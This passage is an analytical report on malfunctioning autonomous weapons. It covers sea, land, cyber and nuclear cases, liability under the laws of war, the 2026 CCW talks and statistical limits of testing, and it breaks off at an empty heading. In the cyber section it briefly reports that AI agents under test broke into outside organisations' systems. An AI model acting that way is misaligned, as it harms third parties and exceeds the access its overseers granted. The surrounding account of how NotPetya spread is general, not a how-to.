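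In July 2026 American forces used sea drones in combat for the first time, sending three Corsair boats against a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Bandar Abbas in Iran. *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the Navy confirmed the GARC's first live-fire exercise later that month. The Bandar Abbas facility does not move, so planners could choose it in advance and the Corsairs did not need to select a target themselves. Hunting moving ships would be a much harder test of their software.

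### Undersea

Seawater blocks nearly all radio signals, and sound carries little data over long distances, so an underwater drone has to do almost everything alone. Anduril says its Dive-LD completed a 120-hour mission over hundreds of nautical miles, using its onboard computer to navigate, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Unmanned and Autonomous Systems Simultaneously Coordinated with Command and Control Software* (2024). This is the company's description of its own demonstration, which tested navigation, not attacks.

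Suppose an armed vehicle goes on a mission of that length, with orders to torpedo warships inside a box that borders neutral waters. It can't receive satellite navigation signals while submerged, so it estimates its position from its speed and heading. If the error grows by half a per cent of the distance travelled, the estimate will be off by two kilometres after 400 kilometres. The vehicle could then attack a ship on the neutral side of the line while its own records showed the ship inside the box. If a ceasefire begins during the mission and the vehicle checks for messages once a day, it could keep attacking for almost 24 hours afterwards.

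Scharre gives undersea warfare as an example of a setting without civilians, where forces could probably use autonomous weapons lawfully if they restricted the time and area enough. He is right that there are no civilians underwater, but many torpedoes are meant for surface ships, and a wrongly identified ferry could have a thousand passengers. Even a correctly identified submarine might be the wrong target, because if it carried nuclear missiles, its owner could see the attack as the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces.

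There is no well-documented case of an autonomous underwater vehicle attacking the wrong target. That is weak evidence of safety, because few such weapons have seen combat and almost no one would witness a failure on the seabed.

### Land

On land, fighters and civilians use the same roads and buildings, and a soldier can stop being a lawful target within a second by surrendering. For example, a small drone whose recogniser has a class labelled "person" might detect an enemy soldier in a trench and start its dive. If the soldier then drops his rifle and raises his hands, the picture still contains a person, so the recogniser's score stays above the threshold and the drone hits him.

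Engineers could train the drone's software to recognize surrendering people as a separate class. They would need pictures of surrenders taken from above, in smoke and at night, and of wounded soldiers who cannot raise their arms. The software would also have to be able to break off an attack in the last second of a dive, and the drone would then need somewhere safe to go.

Cheap drones like the Molniya that hit Zaporizhzhia are a risk because armies can launch so many of them. Russia and Ukraine have each built more than a million small drones in a year, though people steer most of them. A drone with one warhead can make only one wrong attack, but if an army launches 1,000 a day and 2 per cent hit the wrong thing, it will make 20 wrong attacks a day.

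Target lists can repeat an error on a similar scale. Israel's Lavender program rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, according to the Israeli +972 Magazine. *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026) summarises the magazine's findings that the program listed over 37,000 people and that the military approved it although checks of a random sample had found a 10 per cent error rate. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The Israeli military has denied using an AI system to identify militants. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, since it did not launch anything, but an autonomous weapon hunting individual fighters would also have to tell militants from other people. It would have less information than a program that could draw on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million people.

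### Cyber

Attack code that copies itself cannot run out of ammunition. The best-known example is NotPetya, which the American and British governments attribute to the Russian military. On 27 June 2017 it began to spread through an update to M.E.Doc, a tax and accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used.

NotPetya collected passwords from an infected computer's memory and used them to log in to other machines on the same network. It could also spread through Windows flaws that Microsoft had already fixed but many users had not patched. It then made each infected computer's files unreadable and displayed a ransom demand, although paying would not bring the files back.

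The code spread to other countries through the networks of multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. The code also hit the American drug maker Merck and Rosneft, a Russian state-controlled oil company. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

NotPetya selected which machines to attack without an operator, much as an autonomous weapon does, although it used no AI. Whether its spread abroad was a failure depends on what the attackers wanted. It searched connected networks rather than the whole internet, which suggests that Ukraine was the main target. But the attackers went after a program used across Ukrainian business, so they could have expected to reach foreign companies with offices there. The damage to Rosneft makes it more likely that they failed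 to foresee the spread, although they may have accepted it.

Suppose each copy of a self-spreading program infects one more computer every ten minutes. One infected computer becomes 64 after an hour and about 260,000 after three. Stopping the program after three hours instead of one would therefore multiply the damage by about 4,000. A real outbreak slows down as it runs out of vulnerable machines, but until then delay does far more harm than it does with drones, which attack at a steady rate and stop when they run out of missiles.

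Designers can limit the damage a cyber weapon does even where it spreads widely. Stuxnet, the code that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, also infected many computers outside its intended target. Most of those computers suffered little harm because the destructive part of the code ran only where it found a particular arrangement of industrial equipment. Stuxnet was also programmed to stop spreading after a set date. Both limits worked without any contact with Stuxnet's makers.

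Fixed limits like these may be harder to write for software that works out its own methods. *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* reports, for example, that in 2026 AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the systems of outside organisations.

### Nuclear

Human control is strongest over nuclear weapons, because a single mistaken launch could kill more people than any other failure described here. Automation creates risk mostly through the warnings that leaders receive before they decide whether to launch.

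On the night of 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, had only minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, because an American missile would take about half an hour to arrive. He reported a false alarm. It later turned out that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had looked like rocket exhaust to the satellite's sensors.

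Petrov doubted the warning partly because he thought a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles. The computer was designed to detect launches and could not assess whether a country would start a nuclear war with only five. Petrov also knew that the system was new and that ground radars had detected nothing. A program could have checked the radar data without him. Requiring confirmation from a different kind of sensor would have stopped this alarm, but it would lose several minutes in a real attack.

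People often describe Petrov as the man who prevented a nuclear war, which may overstate how close war came. He could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have rejected the warning too. Much of the account also depends on what he recalled years later. The incident is good evidence that an automated system can give a false warning with high confidence, but much weaker evidence of what the Soviet leadership would have done.

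Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear use. Britain and France joined it in a similar pledge that year. A statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2024 was narrower: it covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the information that leads to it. An American defence law passed the following month makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

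Russia was not a party to either international statement. Neither statement is a treaty, and neither provides for inspections. Even with inspections, it would be hard to confirm what a country's warning software does. Fujimoto and Benz note that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Its end leaves the two countries with less routine contact through which they could negotiate a rule on automation, which the treaty did not regulate.

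The wording of the pledges is also open to interpretation. A president may order a launch after software has classified sensor readings as missiles. Under the 2022 American wording, a person should be involved in that earlier step too, because it informs the decision. The US–China statement does not clearly require this. An officer in Petrov's position who only passed on the computer's assessment would satisfy that statement as long as someone above him made the final decision.

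### One false track in several domains

Armed forces are connecting their ships, aircraft and other units so that any of them can act on what another detects. In Lanternfish, a 2026 US Navy exercise, seabed sensors tracked underwater drones and alerted Navy operators through the Lattice software without anyone relaying the information, according to Naval News' *Ultra Maritime, Anduril Track UUV Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise*.

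Suppose a sensor mistakes a civilian survey vehicle for an enemy underwater drone on its way to a port. The false track appears on every connected screen within seconds. A frigate moves towards it and switches on its targeting radar. A patrol aircraft drops a torpedo on the reported position. A cyber unit has standing orders to disrupt whoever controls an attack on the port, so it releases code into the other country's naval communications.

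All three units have acted on the same sensor reading. The other country detects a warship, an aircraft and a cyber-attack at about the same time, which looks much more like a planned offensive than a mistake. When the other country's coastal missile batteries switch on their radars, the first country's network records them as further signs of an attack. The two sides could then escalate as in the feedback model, though each reply might come in a different domain from the action that provoked it. This makes it harder to reply with equal force, because there is no agreed way to compare a missile strike with the disabling of a communications network.

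An analyst may notice the error five minutes later and delete the track from the shared picture. The frigate can then turn round, but the torpedo may still be running and the code may already have spread beyond the naval network. The actions that are hardest to reverse therefore have the most influence on how the incident ends.

The link to nuclear forces is less direct. Fujimoto and Benz report that the Pentagon's plan for a joint command network, JADC2, includes connecting it with nuclear command and communications. The president would still have to order a missile launch, so a false submarine track could not cause one by itself. But officers who assess nuclear warnings might also see the false track, and could interpret an ambiguous satellite reading differently if they thought a naval battle had begun.

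Connecting forces can also prevent accidents. A working data link would probably have saved the Super Hornet over the Red Sea, and a second type of sensor gave Petrov a reason to doubt the satellites. The benefit depends on whether the network adds independent observations or only distributes the same one more widely. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office recommended that the Pentagon create a framework to measure the joint network's progress and a way to share lessons from it. There may therefore not yet be good figures on whether the network corrects more errors than it spreads.

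No public record describes a false track that set off autonomous weapons in several domains. The closest case is the Gettysburg accident, in which errors in a shared tactical picture led a ship to fire at aircraft, but people decided to fire and the failure did not spread further.

### Which variables matter most

The harm a failing weapon can do depends on how much ammunition it has and how long it takes to correct, and which matters more varies by domain. A cheap land drone has one warhead, so the harm depends mostly on how many drones are launched and how many civilians are nearby. A warship with dozens of missiles can keep firing, so correction time matters more. An underwater vehicle may be out of contact for a day or more, long enough to use every torpedo, so carrying fewer torpedoes would reduce the risk more than a faster response from headquarters would. Self-copying code needs built-in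 limits on where and how long it runs. For nuclear weapons, safeguards would have to prevent even the first wrong attack.

Speed alone is a poor guide to how dangerous an autonomous weapon is. A Phalanx gun fires within seconds, but it covers a small area around a ship, and the crew can switch it off. A slow underwater vehicle that nobody can contact for days could do more damage. Speed matters most when a weapon can also attack many times, or when a fast enemy leaves people no time to intervene.

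Over the next few years, land drones seem likely to cause the most unintended deaths, because armies are making so many of them and using them near civilians. Self-copying code could damage more property across more countries, though it would usually cause fewer direct deaths. A nuclear mistake is much less likely than either, but it would do so much harm that the risk is still serious. These are judgements about the variables, and comparable accident rates, which no one has published, could overturn them.

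The evidence is better for American air and naval forces than for most others, partly because pilots often survive to describe what happened and the Navy publishes some of its investigations. Its report on the Gettysburg accident is 152 pages long, even with the accountability findings redacted. No army has published a comparable investigation of an autonomous drone that killed the wrong people on land.

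## Malfunctions under the laws of war

When a drone kills civilians by mistake, the people who launched it have not necessarily broken the law. The laws of war mostly judge an attack by what the attackers knew, or should have found out, beforehand. The same malfunction can therefore be a blameless accident at first and a violation later, if the attackers have since learned of the fault or should have.

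### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine have joined it. The United States and Israel have not, but they accept many of its rules as customary law, which binds every state.

The principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and whose destruction offers a definite advantage at the time. Attackers may not target civilians, or soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, and they may not use a weapon they cannot aim at a specific military objective. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The duty to take precautions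 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and times that endanger fewer civilians, and call off an attack when the target turns out to be wrong.

These rules allow for honest error. An officer who attacks a bus with good reason to believe it is full of troops has not deliberately aimed at civilians, even if the passengers turn out to be schoolchildren. But a state can still be liable for carelessness. In 2004 an international claims commission held Eritrea liable for bombs that hit a school and its neighbourhood in the Ethiopian town of Mekele in 1998, because Eritrea had taken too little care over the bombing runs and had then failed to prevent a recurrence. The commission did not find that Eritrea had meant to hit civilians.

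Autonomous weapons complicate the duty to verify targets, because nobody can verify a target that the weapon has yet to choose. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, proposes treating each engagement as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) compares this with laying a mine. Whoever activates the weapon must therefore be satisfied that every strike it might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. That judgement has to allow for the risk of error and malfunction.

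Lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. But if it began only when the weapon detected a target, no person would be making a decision at the moment the law requires one.

The munition that searched a district of 10,000 vehicles would have hit something other than a tank about ten times in eleven. An officer who knew those odds and launched it anyway would probably violate the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution. The attack would not really be aimed at tanks, it would be likely to harm civilians for little military advantage, and a drone with an operator might have attacked the tanks with less risk to civilians. An officer who sent the same munition over a stretch of the front that civilians had left might violate none of these rules.

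The rules generally don't cover fratricide, so destroying a friendly tank by mistake is normally a matter for military discipline.

### The first wrong strike and the eleventh

Suppose an army fields munitions that mistake cranes for tanks. Its engineers tested them against tanks, trucks and tractors, but never cranes. A colonel launches one over a stretch of front where reconnaissance has found tanks and few civilians. It dives into a crane and kills the driver.

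This first strike is probably not a violation, provided the tests were reasonable and the colonel checked the area. It might be one if the engineers left civilian vehicles out of the tests to save time, or if the search box included a building site that anyone could see on the map.

After 400 launches, the army has ten reports of the same error, a rate of 2.5 per cent. Although the munition has not changed, the officer who launches the next one now has to treat cranes as something it will attack. On the ICRC's reasoning, launching it over a port full of cranes would be an indiscriminate attack, while launching it over farmland with no cranes could still be lawful. A driver's death is also now foreseeable, because the army should expect about one wrong strike in every 40 launches under similar conditions. The army has to count that harm when it weighs proportionality.

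The reports also make more precautions feasible. The army could keep search boxes away from building sites, send a piloted drone to look first, or withdraw the munition until engineers have retrained the model. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon can't excuse skipping a precaution that another available weapon would have allowed.

Ten reports is not a fixed threshold. One report with clear photographs of the wreckage might be enough, while ten unsupported claims by the enemy might only create a duty to investigate. If ten brigades receive one report each and nobody combines them, every colonel can honestly believe that the local case was a fluke. Commanders are legally expected to use the information reasonably available to them, so the army may be at fault for not sharing the reports even if no colonel is. Similarly, before 2003, testers knew that the Patriot system could mistake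 aircraft for missiles, but its crews did not.

If the munition has no radio link, the ten reports may never exist. An army that avoids inspecting the results of its strikes could keep launching the munition in almost honest ignorance of its malfunctions. The duty to take precautions limits this excuse, because the duty covers information that commanders could feasibly have obtained.

### What makes it a war crime

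A violation of the laws of war is not always a crime. Under Article 30 of the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), a person is normally guilty only if they acted with intent and knowledge. They must have meant to cause the result, or have known that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have interpreted this as virtual certainty, so awareness of a risk is not enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for attacks on civilians, but negligence was not.

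With a known error rate, it matters a great deal how a court counts. A single launch of the faulty munition has a 2.5 per cent chance of hitting a crane, which is far from certain. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such strike in 200 launches is:

1 − 0.975^200 ≈ 99.4 per cent

A general who orders all 200 can be virtually certain that some crane will be hit, but a colonel who launches one cannot. On a related problem in proportionality, the ICRC would weigh strikes together only when they form part of one concerted attack with defined limits. No court has settled how this would work for a fleet of autonomous weapons. Prosecutors would also struggle to show that the general made civilians the target, because knowing that some strikes will go wrong is not the same thing. They would more likely charge him with launching attacks that he knew would cause clearly excessive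 civilian harm, but the excess is hard to prove if the munition also destroys many tanks.

### Operators, commanders, developers and states

An operator who launches the munition on orders, without knowing about the fault, has no criminal intent, but one who sees the cranes and launches it knowing what it will do may have such intent.

A commander who orders an unlawful attack can be directly guilty. Command responsibility is a separate form of liability for failing to control subordinates. Under Article 28 of the ICC statute, it applies to a military commander who had effective control over forces that committed crimes, knew or should have known about the crimes, and did not take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than intent, which makes the doctrine attractive for cases of neglect. But the doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate,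 and a munition can't commit one. If the operator who launched it was also innocent, the commander isn't liable under this doctrine.

Developers rarely face criminal liability unless they knowingly help someone commit a crime. Victims might sue them for a defective product, but American law gives military contractors strong protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that a contractor is protected if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not. Because the equipment must meet the specifications, this defence protects a company better against claims over faulty logic than over coding errors. It is less clear whether the defence covers a learned model's unintended inference, because the specification may set only how accurate the model must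 be.

States are responsible for what their armed forces do, and a claimant does not have to prove that any individual was guilty. The Mekele decision required neither a named culprit nor an intention to kill civilians. But a state is not liable for every accident. The claimant must still show that the state broke a rule, and the rule on precautions requires only what was feasible. Lawyers disagree about whether a state violates the rule on distinction when its forces make an honest and reasonable mistake.

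| | First strike on a crane | Launch near cranes after ten reports |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Probably not liable | Possibly guilty of a crime if they knew of the fault |
| Commander | Probably not liable if the checks were reasonable | Possibly guilty, and open to military discipline for neglect |
| Developer | Possible civil claim, often blocked | Stronger claim if the company hid the fault |
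| State | Responsible if it took too few precautions | Very likely responsible |

### The accountability gap

In *Mind the Gap* (2015), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic argued that autonomous weapons create an "accountability gap". They reasoned that a machine can't be guilty or suffer punishment, that its operator and commander will usually lack criminal intent, and that command responsibility does not apply because the machine is not a subordinate who commits crimes. Immunities would also block most lawsuits against the armed forces and the manufacturer, so victims would get no justice and nobody would have much reason to prevent further deaths. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that when a drone flies behind enemy lines without a communications link, nobody can verify what it detected, even after the strike.

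The main reply is that people remain responsible because they program, approve and launch the weapon. Castellanos-Jankiewicz cites the legal scholar Michael Schmitt for this position. The ICRC agrees that humans always make the decision to launch and cannot delegate the legal judgement to a machine, but it still wants new rules.

The reply is right that the law imposes duties on people at every stage, and that a commander who ignores ten reports can't blame the software. It is less convincing on whether anyone will be held accountable for the harm. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of some victims sued the US government and companies that helped build the Aegis system. A US appeals court dismissed the claims in 1992. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians on board, without admitting liability.

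A human captain had made that decision, so much of the gap predates autonomous weapons. Autonomy widens it by moving the last human decision to an earlier point, when people know less about the target, and by leaving fewer witnesses. Criminal law is poorly suited to closing the gap, because punishing people for accidents they could not have foreseen would be unjust. Compensation without proof of fault would be easier to defend. A 1972 treaty already makes states pay for any damage their space objects do on the ground, even if they took every care, and a similar rule could cover autonomous weapons. However, it would compensate victims only if states agreed to pay.

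### Responsibility for the Zaporizhzhia deaths

Castellanos-Jankiewicz illustrates the gap with the Russian drone that killed three people near a petrol station, and asks who intended their deaths. Perhaps nobody did, but a prosecutor might not need to prove intent to kill, because the ICC statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at a civilian object. If investigators are right that the operators programmed the drone to hit a propane tank at the station, and they knew the station was civilian, the attack was criminal from the start, and the drone's failure to get round a building would be no defence.

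The accountability gap matters more if the station was a lawful target, for example because it was fuelling army vehicles. The operators could then say that they had aimed at a military objective and the drone had missed. A court would have to ask how many casualties they expected from exploding propane in a city in the morning, whether they could have attacked at night or used a piloted drone, and how often the experimental guidance had failed before. If the operators knew that earlier drones had hit buildings, the case would resemble the eleventh crane. If this was the first such failure, a conviction for the deaths would be much less likely, though the choice of time and place could still have been a failure to take precautions.

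The ICC can try Russians for crimes committed in Ukraine, although Russia is not a member. In 2024 it issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian military figures over strikes on Ukraine's power grid, but it has none of them in custody. Identifying the drone's operators and proving what they knew would be even harder.

Russia's responsibility as a state is easier to establish. Its forces launched the drone, and the invasion was unlawful, so Russia may owe compensation for the deaths even if the attack on the station complied with the laws of war. The Council of Europe already keeps a register of such damage in Ukraine, but the obstacles to getting Russia to pay are more political than legal.

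### Reviewing weapons that change

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider how the state normally expects to use the weapon, not every possible misuse. For a munition that attacks tanks, they would look at how its software defines a tank, the evidence on its errors, and where commanders plan to send it.

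A rifle usually changes little in the ten years after its legal review, but a learned model might change every two weeks as engineers add pictures of new camouflage or a new type of vehicle. If a thorough review takes three months, the army will be using a model about six versions newer by the time the lawyers finish. The ICRC says that a change requires a new review if it affects how the weapon selects or attacks targets. This test is sensible but hard to apply, because adding 500 photographs of one new tank may alter how the model classifies tractors, even though nobody changed the code or meant to affect tractors.

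Lawyers could approve a range of changes in advance, such as retraining that does not change the target class and passes a fixed set of tests. This would be quicker, but it relies on the tests, and the faulty munition would pass every time if they included no cranes. The procedure would fail entirely for a weapon that kept learning after launch, because nobody would have reviewed the version that attacked.

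Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their weapons reviews, and no outside body checks them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Russia reviewed the guidance system used in Zaporizhzhia, or whether any review covered the version used there.

### A ban on unpredictable weapons

The ICRC considers good weapons reviews essential but insufficient, partly because states disagree about what the existing rules require. It wants a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It compares using such a weapon to "blind firing". The treaty would also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and only where no civilians are present. The treaty would limit how long these weapons operate, how far they range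 and how many strikes they make.

The word "sufficiently" is difficult to apply. The ICRC argues that a commander could not reasonably anticipate the effects of a complex swarm if its behaviour can be described only by probabilities. But artillery shells also scatter unpredictably, and armies can use them lawfully because gunners know roughly how large an area the shells will fall in. A munition with a well-measured 2.5 per cent error rate may be more predictable than one with no recorded errors. The ban would therefore work best against weapons whose error rate nobody can estimate for the place where they will operate. The proposed limits on targets and places would do more than the ban to prevent the crane deaths.

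### The Geneva talks of 2026

States have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement. Their expert group had until September 2026 to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to the United Nations' *Provisional agenda* (2026). The group therefore did not have to decide whether the instrument would be binding.

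The group's July draft dealt directly with malfunctions. It prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its users could not anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. It also called for weapons to be tested in realistic and varied conditions and to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations, but objected that it did not ban targeting people and no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature.

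The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls it "heavily watered-down" and blames Russia and the United States. Castellanos-Jankiewicz considers it a good start because it covers human control before and during use. But he points out that once jamming cuts a drone's link, only the decisions made before launch count, and that the report assigns no responsibility to the companies that build these weapons. The report is not a treaty and created no binding obligations.

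The CCW's Review Conference met from 16 November until the early hours of the 21st. Austria, Brazil and five other states wanted to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a campaigners' count of 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. Russia maintained that existing law already governs these weapons and blocked the agenda on the first day, so the talks continued informally. According to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), the United States proposed five more years of discussion on voluntary guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules.

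According to Løvold, the draft at about two in the morning still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. The final decision gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument by consensus. States will not decide whether it should be binding until it has been drafted.

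The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The decision continues a process that includes the main military powers, but each of them can veto the result. The CCW is therefore unlikely to produce a binding rule on malfunctioning autonomous weapons until at least 2028, and states will have to rely on the duties in Additional Protocol I and customary law.

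Løvold argues that states serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the CCW. States did this with landmines after the CCW adopted only restrictions in 1996. A year later, a large group of them banned anti-personnel mines in a separate treaty. Mine casualties fell greatly, but the United States and Russia never joined, and five European states that border Russia have recently left. An autonomous weapons treaty made this way would probably lack several of the countries that are building the most of these weapons.

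## Testing, design limits and approval rules

Supervisors mostly shorten failures rather than prevent them, so prevention depends largely on the people who test, design and approve weapons. Testing is the most obvious check, but showing that a serious failure is rare takes many trials.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a weapon goes through *n* trials without attacking anything it shouldn't. Its true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero, because a weapon that seldom fails will often get through a test by luck. If the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Engineers usually work out how high *p* could be before a clean record became less than 5 per cent likely:

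(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can be fairly confident that the weapon fails less than once in 100 trials. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or more than four years at 20 flights a day. If the weapon fails once, the required total rises to about 47,000 trials, and if it fails twice, to about 63,000. These totals assume that the engineers don't fix the fault, because a fix changes the weapon and strictly speaking they should then start counting again.

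An error rate of one in 10,000 isn't especially low either. If each trial is one encounter with a vehicle, 100 munitions that each pass 1,000 vehicles would have 100,000 encounters and mistake a vehicle for a tank about ten times.

The trials also have to be independent. Thirty thousand camera frames from 60 flights over the same range may provide little more evidence than 60 trials, which would show only that the failure rate is below 5 per cent.

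A simulator could run 30,000 flights far more cheaply, but the results apply to real flights only if the simulation is realistic enough. The simulator's builders may also overlook the same things as the weapon's designers. If nobody thought of cranes, for example, the simulation won't include any.

### Retraining, new terrain and an adapting enemy

Suppose only 300 of the 30,000 failure-free trials, or 1 per cent, took place at dusk. For an officer who launches the weapon only at dusk, the failure rate could be as high as 1 per cent, which is a hundred times the upper limit calculated from all the trials. The officer has no direct evidence about the failure rate in a type of terrain that the trials never included.

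Some faults will never appear in testing, however many trials are run, if no trial recreates the conditions that expose them. The Patriot lost track of Scuds only after running for about 20 hours, so it would have passed 30,000 eight-hour trials unless somebody measured how far the range gate had shifted.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines reliability as performing without failure "under given conditions", while its definition of robustness includes performing "outside intended operating conditions". A clean test record is mainly evidence of reliability.

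Retraining weakens that evidence too, since the old trials tested a different model. If engineers retrain the model every two weeks, they would need more than 2,000 trials a day to repeat the full test each time. They would probably test each new model on the same set of old pictures instead. This can show that the new model is no worse on those pictures, but not how it handles anything else.

The formula treats failures as random, but an enemy looks for them. If one decoy design in 10,000 fools the recogniser, the enemy will build 500 copies of that design.

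### Formal proof

A formal proof can cover every possible input to a program, while a test covers only a sample. Engineers write a requirement as a mathematical statement, such as "the program never sends the fire command when the reported position is outside the box". A computer then checks each step of a proof that the code always meets this requirement.

A well-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009 its developers finished a proof that its roughly 9,000 lines of code matched their specification, after about 20 person-years of work. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, later funded a project that installed seL4 on an uncrewed helicopter. Hackers who started with control of one part of the onboard computer could not reach the flight controls. Such proofs require less work as AI systems get better at writing them, but people still have to decide what to prove.

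A proof can show only that the software meets its specification. Trying to prove that the munition attacks only within its local time window would have exposed the Universal Time error. But if the specification allows attacks on any tank in the box, a valid proof will not protect friendly tanks that arrive early.

Learned models are even harder to verify, because nobody can define a tank mathematically in terms of pixels. Researchers can prove narrower claims, such as that small changes to the pixels of one picture will not change the label the model gives it. Such a proof does not rule out the model mislabeling a crane in a different picture.

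A proof also cannot correct the information a program receives. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that early in the 2026 war in Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Software that followed such a label perfectly would still direct an attack at the school. Similarly, if an enemy fakes satellite navigation signals, a munition can leave its search box while its reported position stays inside.

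Formal proof is probably most useful for a small program between the learned model and the warhead. When the model selects a target, the program permits the attack only if the weapon is inside its authorized area, before its deadline and within its ammunition allowance. The weapon may still hit the wrong object in that area, such as a crane, but these checks limit the damage.

### Limits built into the weapon

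Each limit in the table breaks a cascade at a different link, and each makes the weapon less useful in some way.

| Limit | How it breaks the cascade | Military cost |
|---|---|---|
| Time and area | A bad targeting rule meets fewer objects | Targets escape by leaving the box or waiting |
| Ammunition cap | Attacks stop even if nobody notices the fault | More drones or flights for the same number of targets |
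| Permitted target types | Detecting a person or lorry cannot lead to an attack | Troops on foot or in civilian vehicles escape |
| Stopping when uncertain | A weak detection does not become a confirmed target | Missed targets, which an enemy can cause on purpose |
| Independently written software | One flaw is less likely to affect the whole fleet | Two development and test programmes |
| Staged fielding | A fault can appear in ten weapons before 1,000 have it | Slower build-up and loss of surprise |
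| Incident reporting | One unit's accident warns the others | Crews' time, and radio signals that reveal positions |

Halving the radius of a search circle cuts its area by three quarters, and often cuts the number of cranes and tractors the weapon might mistake for targets by about as much. But software can enforce the circle only if it has the weapon's correct position, and a deadline only if its clock is right. A small fuel tank limits distance and time more crudely, but a coding error can't extend that limit.

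A list of permitted targets limits which labelled objects a weapon may attack, but it does not make the labels more accurate. If tanks are on the list and the model labels a crane "tank", the weapon may attack the crane. An enemy who notices that the drones never attack lorries will also start moving ammunition in them. The list is still useful where soldiers and civilians look alike from above, because a drone that cannot attack anything labelled "person" does not have to tell them apart.

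A rule to stop when uncertain could have saved the farmer's shed, whose score never rose above 0.85. If the designers had passed scores to the weapon-assignment software and set a second threshold at 0.9, the software could have referred any object scoring between 0.6 and 0.9 to an operator. This rule fails when the model gives an unfamiliar object a high score. A weapon also needs a safe way to stop, which is harder for a loitering munition than for a boat, because a boat can idle but the munition must eventually come down with a live warhead.

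Writing a fleet's software twice gives limited protection, because separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. In 1986 the computer scientists Nancy Leveson and John Knight published an experiment in which students at two universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of a million test inputs, far more than would be expected if their errors were unrelated. Some parts of the problem were hard, and different students got them wrong. An army that splits 1,000 drones between two programs may halve the damage from a flaw in one of them, but it has to run 30,000 trials of each and will still be exposed to errors in the shared specification.

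Staged fielding works well for fairly common faults. If a munition mistakes a crane for a tank in 2.5 per cent of launches, the first ten launches have a 22 per cent chance of including at least one such strike, and the first 100 have a 92 per cent chance. The army must also inspect the results to find the fault. A fault that appears only on a particular date, or after many hours of running, can easily go undetected in the early stages. Each stage also gives the enemy a chance to capture a weapon and study it while only a few are in use.

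Incident reports are more useful if they include near misses, which are usually more common than accidents. The reports expose weaknesses, so an army has good reason to keep them secret, but much less reason to withhold them from its own brigades.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

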